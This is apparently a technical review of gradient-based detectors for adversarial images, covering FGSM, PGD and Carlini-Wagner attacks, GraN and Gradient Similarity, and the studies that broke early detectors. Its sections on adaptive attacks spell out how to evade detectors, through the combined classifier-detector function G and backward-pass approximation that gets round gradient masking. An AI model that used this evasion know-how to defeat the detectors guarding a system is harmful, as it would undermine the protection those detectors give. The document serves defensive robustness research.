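# Detecting Adversarial Inputs from a Neural Network's Raw Gradients

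## Adversarial inputs, gradients and what a detector must do

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. A barely visible change to the pixels can be enough to change the network's output from "whale" to "turtle", as in an example from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard's *DeepFool* (2015). The network often gives the wrong answer with high confidence. In Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), a network misclassified 87% of the small colour photographs altered in this way and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. An attack can also work without feeding a file directly into the model. In *Adversarial examples in the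 physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered images, photographed the prints with a phone, and found that the classifier still misclassified a large fraction of them.

One defence is to train the classifier to answer correctly despite the alteration, but this is hard. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it got only 46% of images right under their strongest attack. The alternative is to leave the classifier as it is and add a detector, which flags suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them.

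Since about 2018, one family of detectors has used the gradient that an input produces in the network being protected, called the target model. Early versions reduced the gradient to a few numbers, such as its length. DA3G, from 2021, feeds the gradient's individual entries (the raw gradient) to a second neural network, called the alarm model, which scores how suspicious each input is.

### From logits to loss

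A classifier takes in an image as a list of pixel values and computes one number for each class. These numbers, the logits, can be of any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ of $C$ classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here the first.

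Training requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, which is the loss. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class $y$:

$$L = -\log p_y$$

In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches one, and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

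### Two gradients of one loss

The loss depends on the network's weights $\theta$, the input $x$ and the label $y$. A gradient is a list of derivatives, and two gradients of this loss matter here.

The parameter gradient, $\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$, has one entry for each weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases and the image stays the same. Training repeatedly computes this gradient and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

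The input gradient, $\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$, is computed with the weights fixed and has one entry for each pixel value, or 3,072 for a 32-by-32 colour image. Attackers use it because it shows which way to shift each value to raise the loss.

Software computes both by backpropagation, which starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. For softmax with cross-entropy, the starting vector is the probabilities minus the label, where the label is a "one-hot" vector with a 1 for the given class and 0 for all others. In the example above, the starting vector is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09) if the label is the first class and (0.67, 0.24, −0.91) if it is the third. As Lust and Condurache (2020) note in *GraN*, a large distance between output and label therefore directly increases all the gradient values that backpropagation then computes.

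A gradient detector computes the parameter gradient for a single input, as in training, but leaves the weights unchanged. It uses only the gradient, which lists the changes that the input would call for. *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection* (2020), which deals with unusual data rather than attacks, contrasts this with the more common practice of reading activations, the values that neurons take on while they process an input. According to the paper, activations characterise how much of the input corresponds to what the network has learned, while gradients characterise the update that the input would require.

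Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a classifier trained only on the handwritten digits 0 to 8. A handwritten 9 resembles the training digits and should require only modest changes to the weights, while a picture of a dog should require large ones. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis*, by Lee, Lehman and colleagues (2023), explains the idea in terms of learned features. A network trained on the digits 0 and 6 has learned curves but no straight lines, so it can only approximate a 1 using features that do not fit. Adding 7 to the training set gives the network a straight-line feature it can use.

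Unlike a dog among digits, an adversarial 9 still looks like an ordinary 9 to the eye, so the argument from unfamiliarity does not quite carry over. *Gradient Similarity* (Dhaliwal and Shintre, 2018) offers a more specific reason to expect a large gradient. Most attacks stop close to the boundary between two classes, where a small shift in the weights changes the loss a good deal, so the parameter gradient is large. By the same reasoning, an attack that continues after it has succeeded should move the input away from the boundary, to where the gradient is small. Dhaliwal and Shintre observed this with one of their attacks. Whether the length of the gradient reveals tampering therefore depends on the attack.

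### The missing label

Computing either gradient requires a label $y$. The correct label is known during training but not when the network is in use. If it were, comparing it with the prediction would expose every successful attack, and no detector would be needed. Gradient detectors therefore have to use something else in place of the correct label.

The most common substitute for the true label is the class that the target model predicts. Lust and Condurache use it, and so does DA3G at run time, as Sperl (2023) explains in *Defending Neural Networks with Activation Analysis*, a doctoral thesis by one of DA3G's creators. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a recent anomaly detector that also has no labels for its test inputs and computes the loss against the model's own prediction.

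With this substitution, the gradient on a successful adversarial input describes how the network would have to change to give the wrong class an even higher probability. If that probability is already 0.55, the starting vector for backpropagation has an entry of −0.45 for that class, which is large enough to produce a noticeable gradient. At a probability of 0.999, the entry is −0.001, and the gradient in every earlier layer shrinks accordingly. An attacker can therefore make this gradient very small by making the target model very confident.

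Other detectors use an artificial label that does not depend on the prediction. Lee and colleagues used a vector of all ones, as if the image belonged to every class, with a loss that scores each class separately. Such labels do not appear in training. In their tests on CIFAR-10, adversarial images produced clearly larger gradients than clean ones.

Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, used a label that gives each class the same probability, $1/C$. They were looking for images from unfamiliar categories, not for attacks, and they found the reverse order, with larger gradients for familiar images. This fits their label, since a confident prediction is far from an even spread. When they used the predicted class as the label instead, familiar images had the smaller gradients, though the two groups now overlapped heavily.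 Whether a large gradient is suspicious therefore depends on the label and loss that produced it.

### The standard attacks

Attackers are supposed to make small changes, and researchers measure the size of a change with a norm. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Suppose an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.1 in a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with values from 0 to 1. The l-infinity norm of the change is 0.1 and its l2 norm is 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 under both. The perturbation budget, usually written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change that a test allows under the chosen norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such norm matches human perception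 perfectly.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of that pixel's entry in the input gradient:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute its success to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks, which lets many tiny shifts add up to a large change in the output.

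The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues splits this step into many small ones. It recomputes the gradient each time and clips the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works in much the same way but starts from a random point within the budget, and the attacker can restart it any number of times. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points on each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only input gradients will not do much better than PGD.

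DeepFool looks for the smallest change to an input, normally in the l2 norm, that alters the predicted class. It treats the boundaries between classes as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats from there until the prediction changes. In tests by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, its changes were on average about five times smaller than those of FGSM.

The Carlini-Wagner attack also searches for a small change $\delta$, but by direct optimisation. In its l2 form it minimises

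$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_t(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\right)$$

where $Z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $t$ is the class that the attacker wants. The first term keeps the change small, the second falls as the logit of class $t$ overtakes the others, and the attack tries out values of the constant $c$ to balance them. The number $\kappa$ sets the margin by which class $t$ should win.

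For a gradient detector, where an attack ends relative to the decision boundary matters as much as the size of the perturbation. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack with $\kappa = 0$ end just across the boundary, where the prediction is uncertain and the predicted-class gradient tends to be large. PGD uses its full perturbation budget and can end far beyond the boundary, as can Carlini-Wagner with a larger $\kappa$. A detector that does well on DeepFool may therefore do badly on a much cruder attack.

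### What the attacker knows

An unaware attacker has full access to the target model, including its weights and gradients, but does not know that a detector is present. Papers call this setting "grey-box" or "zero-knowledge". An adaptive attacker also knows the detector, including its parameters, and designs the attack to fool the model and evade the detector. This setting is usually called "white-box" or "perfect-knowledge", but usage varies. In their 2016 paper, Carlini and Wagner use "white-box" for an attacker with complete access to a classifier that has no detector.

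An adaptive attack usually includes the detector's score in the loss it minimises, so that a single search looks for an input that is both misclassified and not flagged by the detector. Carlini and Wagner (2017) used such attacks to evade ten published detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

A simple detector in *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) shows how much the distinction matters. It takes the gradient of the model's output with respect to the input pixels rather than the parameters, and rejects an image when the gradient's norm exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 6% of clean images, 96% of PGD images and every image from the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, but only 22% of images from a version of that attack designed to evade it. Evading the detector raised the median l2 change from 0.34 to 0.81.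 A fair test should report both the detection rate and the size of the change, because a detector that fails to stop an adaptive attacker can still force the attacker to alter the image more.

The argument for testing against adaptive attackers comes from cryptography. Sperl applies Kerckhoffs's principle to neural networks, which means the system should stay secure even if everything about the model and its defences is public. Tests against attackers who are unaware of the detector are still useful, because a detector that fails them will also fail against adaptive attackers. But passing them doesn't show that the detector will work once the attacker learns of it.

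### Scoring a detector

A detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also raises the false positive rate, the share of clean inputs wrongly flagged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. Most papers report the area under this curve, the AUC. It equals the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial input above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

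Researchers can compute the AUC without choosing a threshold, but whoever runs the detector has to choose one. Much of the area under the curve can come from false positive rates that no operator would accept. The method of Huang and colleagues reached an average AUC of 0.86 on large photographs, but at the threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images, it missed 55% of the unfamiliar ones.

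Attacks are also rare in real traffic, but researchers often test on balanced sets. Lust and Condurache, for instance, used equal numbers of misclassified and correctly classified images. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are attacks and that a detector catches 99% of them with a false positive rate of 1%. It raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 clean inputs), so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The detector's AUC could still be well above 0.99, because AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

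In this example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000 just for true alarms to equal false ones. The usual experiments can hardly check a rate that low. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so that rate would mean a single false alarm on the entire set.

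## 2017 to 2018: why early detectors failed against attackers who knew of them

The first detectors for adversarial inputs examined pixel values, activations or outputs rather than gradients. Most of their creators tested them only on attacks designed to fool the classifier but not the detector. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten of these detectors, from the first seven papers on the subject, and evaded all of them. In 2018, another study showed that several other defences had looked strong only because they disrupted the attacker's search.

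### Ten detectors, tested again

Three of the ten detectors trained a neural network to recognise adversarial inputs. Three used principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions in which it varies most. Two applied other statistical tests, one randomly changed the network, and one slightly blurred the image. Seven of the ten had no publicly released code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them.

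Carlini and Wagner used the l2 form of their own attack on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. This attack has no fixed perturbation budget, so it can usually succeed by changing the image more. They therefore also measured the average size of the change with and without the detector.

Besides the unaware and the adaptive attacker, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected" (2017) considers one who knows the detector's type and how it was trained, but not its parameters. This attacker trains a copy on other data, finds inputs that fool the copy, and hopes they also fool the original.

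Six of the ten detectors proved much weaker than believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues described one of the six in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017). They attached a small network to an intermediate layer of an image classifier, froze the classifier's weights, and made an adversarial copy of every training image. They then trained the small network to tell the copies from the originals using that layer's activations. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 90% accurate against attacks that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 10%.

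Carlini and Wagner confirmed that this detector caught about 99% of images made with two simple attacks, FGSM and JSMA (an older method that changes a small number of pixels). Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, with the attacker still unaware of the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% of the adversarial images and wrongly flagged 28% of the clean ones. The adaptive attacker defeated the detector completely, using changes that were 34% larger on average but still invisible to the eye. Hiding the detector's parameters from the attacker hardly helped, since images made against one copy of the detector fooled another copy 84% of the time. That rate rose to 98% with more confident adversarial images and a 28% larger change.

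Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial images had unusual weight on the last principal components, which carry almost none of the variation in clean images. Carlini and Wagner found the same on MNIST and traced it to the black border around each digit, where clean images have pixel values of almost exactly zero and the attacks had made the pixels slightly brighter. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole frame. On MNIST, an attacker can avoid creating it by leaving the border unchanged.

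A detector by Feinman and colleagues did no better on photographs. It estimated how typical an input's activations in the last hidden layer were for the predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical than their originals.

### Classifier and detector as one system

Metzen and colleagues had already tried an adaptive attack on their own detector. At each step, the attack moved the pixels in a weighted mix of two directions, one that raised the classifier's loss and one that lowered the detector's estimated probability that the input was adversarial. At two of the eleven weightings they tried, the detector did little better than guessing and the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%.

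Carlini and Wagner instead merged the two networks into one. Suppose that the classifier has $N$ classes with logits $Z(x)_1, \dots, Z(x)_N$, and that the detector gives a score $D(x)$ that is positive for inputs it flags and negative for inputs it lets through. They defined a combined function $G$ with one extra output, which stands for "alarm":

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N \\ (D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

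Suppose the largest class logit is 4. If the detector's score is 0.5, the extra output is 1.5 × 4 = 6. This is more than 4, so "alarm" wins. If the score is −0.5, the extra output is 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the class with the logit of 4 wins as it would without a detector. (The construction needs the largest logit to be positive. With a largest logit of −4 and a score of 0.5, the extra output would be −6 and the alarm would lose.)

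The attacker can now treat $G$ as an ordinary classifier with $N+1$ classes and run the Carlini-Wagner attack on it. Suppose the logit of 4 already belongs to the attacker's target class, and the next-highest class has a logit of 3. While the detector's score is 0.5, the alarm output is 2 higher than the target class's logit, and the attack keeps changing the image to close that gap. Once the score has fallen to −0.5, the alarm output is no higher than 3, so the target class has the highest output and the image fools both the classifier and the detector.

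Carlini and Wagner built $G$ from logits and kept it mostly linear because this also makes the search easier. If the second term of the attack's loss varies by several orders of magnitude, no single value of the balancing constant $c$ works throughout the search.

The list below gives the average l2 change that an attacker needed against five of the detectors. The attacks on the second and fifth used $G$, and the other three used losses suited to the detector.

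| What the detector used | Images | Without detector | With detector evaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial inputs | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network reading the pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Typicality of the last hidden layer | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Variation under random changes to the network | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Network reading intermediate activations | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

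Changes of 3.7 or 3.8 begin to be noticeable on a digit. The detectors that relied on a second network were the least effective, which suggests that any alarm model may also work poorly. Carlini and Wagner thought this unsurprising, since an attacker who can fool one network can presumably fool two.

Combining detectors did not help much. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three of the ten detectors, including Metzen and colleagues', and flagged an input if any of the three did. Using the highest of the three scores as $D(x)$ in $G$, the paper's attack evaded the combined detector on CIFAR-10 with an average change of 0.18 instead of 0.11. The three detectors often missed the same images. For example, 92% of images made only to evade Metzen's detector also evaded the typicality detector. Researchers later also used $G$ against DA3G.

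### When the attack fails first

The fourth detector in the table resisted $G$. It ran the network many times, switching off a random selection of neurons each time (dropout), and flagged inputs whose outputs varied too much between runs. When Carlini and Wagner included this variation in $G$, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images, so a defender who tested no further could have reported it as fairly robust.

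Carlini and Wagner traced the problem to the attack. The detector computed its score from softmax probabilities instead of logits, so the score varied too widely for any constant $c$ to work. They dropped $G$ and took several copies of the network, each with a fixed set of neurons switched off, then searched for an image that all the copies assigned to the same wrong class. Such an image produces little variation, and 98% of these attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10 the change to the image had to be about five times larger than without the detector, though it was still imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten they had not completely broken.

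Detectors that use parameter gradients could cause the same difficulty, because those gradients can shrink by orders of magnitude as the target model grows more confident. An attack on such a detector may fail only because the attacker used the wrong loss.

### Gradient masking

An attack can fail because no adversarial input exists within the budget, or because the search missed one that does. Gradient masking causes the second kind of failure. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) uses the term for defences that leave the attacker without useful gradients. One of its examples is defensive distillation, a training method that flattens the model's response around its training images. Distillation hid the vulnerable directions but did not remove them. FGSM failed when the attacker computed it on the distilled network, but succeeded when the attacker trained an ordinary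 network to imitate the distilled one, attacked the imitation, and used the resulting images against the distilled network.

It can be hard to tell from a single result whether the detector was strong or the attack was weak. In *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018), an attack through a joint model $G$ of the defended classifier and its detector got fewer than 7% of its images past both. But the attack had also become less successful against the undefended classifier, probably because, as the paper notes, the joint model gave a weaker gradient signal.

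Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers argued that all nine withstood attackers with full access, though most were designed to classify altered images correctly, not to detect them. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets the developers had set.

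Some of the defences used steps with no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Changing a pixel from 0.66 to 0.67 doesn't affect the output, because both values round to 0.7. The gradient is therefore zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

Athalye and colleagues got around this with backward-pass differentiable approximation. The attacker runs the defence unchanged in the forward direction, but replaces the troublesome step with a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. Rounding changes a pixel very little, so the attacker can pretend on the way back that it did nothing. If $g$ is the rounding step and $f$ the classifier, the approximation is

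$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\,\big|_{u = g(x)}$$

For the pixel at 0.66, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.7 and applies it to the original value. Each step is slightly wrong, but after many steps the attack still produces an input that fools the classifier.

One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, turned each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. Combined with training on adversarial inputs, it seemed to keep 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps from zero to one with a ramp on the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 30%. A network given the same kind of training without the encoding kept 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

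The original results for thermometer encoding already contained a warning. Images made on a different network had cut accuracy to 67%, while the direct attack, which had more information, had cut it only to 80%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masking:

- a single-step attack beats an iterative one;
- random sampling finds adversarial inputs that a gradient search misses;
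- a larger budget does not increase the attacker's success;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.

The last sign exposed a detector among the nine. Ma and colleagues had measured how quickly the distances from an input to its successive nearest neighbours grow in the activations of several layers, and found a different pattern for adversarial images. They added this measure to the loss of a Carlini-Wagner attack with no size limit, and every attack failed. Athalye and colleagues explain that the gradient pointed towards the input's current neighbours, although the best direction might have been towards a different set.

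Ma and colleagues' detector failed against an attack that was not designed to evade it. The attack produced images that the classifier misread with high confidence. Classification accuracy fell to 2%, and the detector passed 97% of these images as clean, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. Ma and colleagues had not intended their measure as a defence, but they had argued that it was hard to evade. The same high-confidence attack also shrinks a predicted-class gradient. A detector that uses gradients may also be prone to gradient masking, because the attacker has to differentiate a score that is already built from derivatives.

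### The standard for later papers

Carlini and Wagner made several recommendations, most of which the papers they tested had not followed. They said that anyone who proposes a detector should test it with strong iterative attacks, show that an adaptive attacker fails, and use other datasets besides MNIST. They also recommended releasing the code and reporting at least the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%. Athalye and colleagues added that the adaptive attack must come after the detector's design is final, and that the attacker must be allowed to adapt again if the defender then changes the detector.

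In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this advice into a checklist. They saw no reason to study an attacker who is unaware of the defence, except as a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner had included that attacker in their 2017 paper only to show how weak some detectors were. They now regretted not saying so explicitly, and discouraged others from citing the paper to justify such tests. The checklist also protects defenders, because an attack that exceeds the stated budget does not count as a break.

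It also warns against testing a detector with the same attack used to train it. Metzen and colleagues did this with their second detector, which they trained on fresh adaptive attacks and which stayed above 70% accuracy. Carlini and Wagner defeated a version trained on ordinary attacks, so their result does not show how strong the version trained on adaptive attacks was.

Defences kept failing after 2018. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective.

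Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) applied the standard in *Learning to Verify*. Their detector is a second copy of the classifier, trained on attacks against both copies. It flags an image when it assigns too low a probability to the first copy's prediction. They attacked this detector and four older types directly, each through its own score, with thresholds set to flag about 5% of clean images. The older detectors missed 97% to 100% of the adversarial images, and the new one missed 51% to 57%. On CIFAR-10, the new detector had an AUC of 0.79 but caught only 22% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

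They also tried a Carlini-Wagner-style attack that the detector had not been trained on. It allowed an l2 change of up to 3.0, whereas the main attack could change a CIFAR-10 image by at most about 1.7. This time 96% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images got past the detector. With the threshold set to flag 1% of clean images by mistake, the detector caught only 1.4% of the adversarial ones.

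## 2018 to 2021: detecting attacks by the size and direction of gradients

The first gradient detectors summarized each gradient with a few hand-designed numbers, usually based on its length, its direction, or both. Many different gradients share the same summary. For example, (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−4, 3) all have an l2 norm of 5. A detector that compares only directions cannot distinguish (3, 4) from (0.003, 0.004).

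### Gradient Similarity

Dhaliwal and Shintre started from a question about training data: do training images influence the prediction on an adversarial input differently from the prediction on a clean one? Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate how the loss on a test input $x'$ would change if one training image $x^*$ had been missing from the training set. With $n$ training images, the estimate is

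$$\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla_\theta L(x')^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x^*)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. A positive value means that the loss on $x'$ would rise without $x^*$, so this training image supported the prediction.

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, which makes the calculation slow. Dhaliwal and Shintre left it out and kept the dot product of the two gradients, which they called Gradient Similarity:

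$$GS(x^*, x') = \nabla_\theta L(x')^\top\, \nabla_\theta L(x^*)$$

This shortcut works if multiplying a gradient by $H^{-1}$ changes its length by a constant factor without changing its direction. On 1,000 MNIST training images, the directions before and after multiplication were almost identical (a cosine above 0.999), and the ratio of the lengths stayed between 99 and 107. Dhaliwal and Shintre could not explain why. The result would mean that the loss curves equally in all the directions these gradients span, which would be surprising. They used only an approximation of $H^{-1}$, which may account for part of the match.

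*Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) uses influence functions to find the training images that most support a prediction, then checks where those images rank among the input's nearest neighbours in the network's activations. The supporting images tend to be close neighbours when the input is clean, but this link is much weaker for adversarial inputs.

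The dot product of two vectors equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For a fixed training image, Gradient Similarity therefore depends on the length of the test input's gradient and the cosine between that gradient and the training image's gradient. Dhaliwal and Shintre measured both under six attacks, including two versions of BIM. BIM-A stops as soon as the classifier makes a mistake, while BIM-B always completes ten steps. They used MNIST, DREBIN (a set of Android apps), and CIFAR2, which consists of two classes picked at random from CIFAR-10 to keep the network small.

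The table gives the share of adversarial images whose gradient was longer than the original image's, and the share whose highest cosine similarity with any training gradient was lower than the original's.

| Attack | Longer gradient, MNIST | Longer gradient, CIFAR2 | Lower cosine, MNIST | Lower cosine, CIFAR2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95% | 21% | 93% | 69% |
| BIM-A | 98% | 93% | 97% | 79% |
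| BIM-B | 64% | 2% | 93% | 64% |
| JSMA | 99% | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 88% | 98% | 82% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 100% | 98% | 84% |

Dhaliwal and Shintre's results include several exceptions to the rule that attacks lengthen the gradient, though they present BIM-B as the only one. BIM-B shortened the gradient for 98% of CIFAR2 images but only about a third of MNIST images. FGSM, which also uses its whole budget, shortened it for most CIFAR2 images too, and none of the attacks on DREBIN lengthened it for more than half of the apps. The cosine was more consistent, falling for most inputs under every attack, including BIM-B.

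Their main detector therefore ignores the gradient's length. It computes the cosines between the input's gradient and the gradients of a fixed set of training examples. A logistic regression then turns a weighted sum of these cosines into a probability that the input is adversarial. Any part of the input's gradient at right angles to all of these training gradients affects the cosines only by adding to the gradient's total length, which the cosine formula divides by.

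For attackers unaware of the detector, Dhaliwal and Shintre report an AUC of 0.95 to 1.00 in their summary and at least 0.99 for each attack in their detailed results. They also left each attack out of the training data in turn. Accuracy on the held-out attack was above 96%, except for BIM-B on DREBIN (94%) and MNIST (78%).

For the adaptive tests they used a different detector, with one threshold for the gradient's length and another for its highest cosine. The attacker picks a training image $x_g$ as a guide and tries to give the adversarial image a short gradient that points the same way as the guide's. In the one-phase version, the attacker minimises

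$$\ell(x') + \|\nabla_\theta L(x')\|_2 + \max\left(1 - \cos(x_g, x'),\, 0\right)$$

where $\ell$ is the usual Carlini-Wagner objective and $\cos(x_g, x')$ is the cosine between the two gradients. In the two-phase version, the attacker first fools the classifier with an ordinary attack and then works on the other two terms while keeping the wrong prediction.

On MNIST, the detector kept an AUC of 0.87 to 0.96 against these attacks, and the changes to the images were large. The largest average l2 change was 11.0, equal to shifting every pixel by 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. On CIFAR2, the AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.59, little better than guessing. The l2 changes averaged 4.5 to 5.6, about the same as for ordinary FGSM.

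Dhaliwal and Shintre say they cannot fully explain the failure on CIFAR2, but they suggest that they compared each input with too few training images and that photographs vary too widely. The MNIST result may also be partly due to the attack, which gives its three terms equal weight although the length of a gradient can vary by orders of magnitude. A similar imbalance had made Carlini and Wagner's first attack on the dropout detector look weak. The logistic regression was never tested against an adaptive attacker, so its AUC of 0.99 applies only to the easier case of attackers who do not adapt to the detector.

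### GraN: one number per layer

GraN, short for "gradient norm", uses only the size of the gradient, but measures it separately in each layer. Lust and Condurache designed it for systems such as self-driving cars, which have little computing power to spare. It works in five steps:

1. The target model classifies the image $x$ and predicts a class $y$.
2. A Gaussian filter slightly blurs the image, and the target model processes the blurred copy $\tilde{x}$.
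3. GraN computes the loss of the blurred copy's output against $y$, and backpropagation gives the parameter gradient.
4. GraN replaces the gradient of each layer with its l1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
5. A logistic regression turns these norms into a probability that the prediction is wrong.

The blur helps because the predicted-class gradient almost vanishes when the target model is very confident. Suppose an attack makes the model classify a whale as a turtle with 99.9% probability. The starting vector for backpropagation then has an entry of only −0.001 for "turtle". If blurring removes most of the attacker's change, the probability of "turtle" on the blurred copy might drop to 0.2, and the entry becomes −0.8. A clean image should keep its class after a slight blur, so its gradient stays small. Lust and Condurache found that GraN worked without the blur but gave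 better results with it.

An l1 norm discards the signs of the entries and their positions within the layer. A layer with the gradient (0.6, 0, 0) has the same norm as one with (−0.2, 0.2, 0.2). In the last layer, the norm is the size of the output error times the size of the incoming activations, regardless of which classes and neurons are involved. For the CIFAR-10 network, GraN reduced the whole gradient to 34 numbers.

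Lust and Condurache tested GraN on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They compared it with the nearest-neighbour measure of Ma and colleagues, which Athalye and colleagues had already broken. On CIFAR-10, GraN reached an AUC of at least 0.98 against FGSM, BIM-B, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner, and 0.85 against BIM-A. On SVHN, it reached at least 0.99 against the first four and 0.92 against BIM-A. GraN did better than the older measure in five of seven tests on each of these two datasets, but worse in every test on MNIST, where its AUC against Carlini-Wagner was 0.92. On CIFAR-10, GraN stored 35 parameters, compared with 307,266 for the older measure, and took 0.5% of the time.

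The high score against BIM-B suggests that the blur worked as intended. But Lust and Condurache trained a new logistic regression for every attack, so the one for BIM-B could have scored well just by learning to flag inputs with short gradients as adversarial.

GraN also detects mistakes that involve no attacker. On CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.89 both for unmodified images that the network misclassified and for images that it misclassified because of random noise. This is useful in a car, but an alarm doesn't show whether the cause was an attack or an ordinary error.

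The same researchers later tested GraN under much harder conditions in *GIT* (Lust and Condurache, 2023). They trained the logistic regression on FGSM images alone and tested it on other attacks. They also used deeper networks and counted altered images as acceptable if the target model still classified them correctly, so a detector could no longer succeed just by detecting alterations. The table compares GraN's AUC in the two papers.

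| Attack | CIFAR-10, 2020 | CIFAR-10, 2023 | SVHN, 2020 | SVHN, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.99 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| BIM | 0.85 (A), 1.00 (B) | 0.89 | 0.92 (A), 1.00 (B) | 0.57 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| DeepFool | not tested | 0.82 | not tested | 0.73 |

The AUC fell even for FGSM, the attack GraN was trained on, so the held-out attacks caused only part of the decline. The rest must come from the new networks and the stricter definition of a clean image.

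GIT, Lust and Condurache's successor to GraN, keeps the layer norms but computes them for five versions of the image: the original, three filtered copies, and a reconstruction by an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input). After the same FGSM-only training, it scored 0.94 to 0.99 on the four CIFAR-10 attacks. The gain suggests that GraN's choice of blur had limited it at least as much as its use of norms.

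The 2020 paper on GraN includes no adaptive attack. One would be easy to set up because a Gaussian filter is differentiable. An attacker who knows about the blur can compute gradients through it and look for a change that fools the target model on both the sharp and the blurred image.

### Thresholds on the input gradient

Other detectors from this period used the input gradient. Its length has a direct meaning, since it shows how fast the loss can rise as the pixels change. For a small step of size $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction,

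$$L(x + \varepsilon d) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x L(x)\|$$

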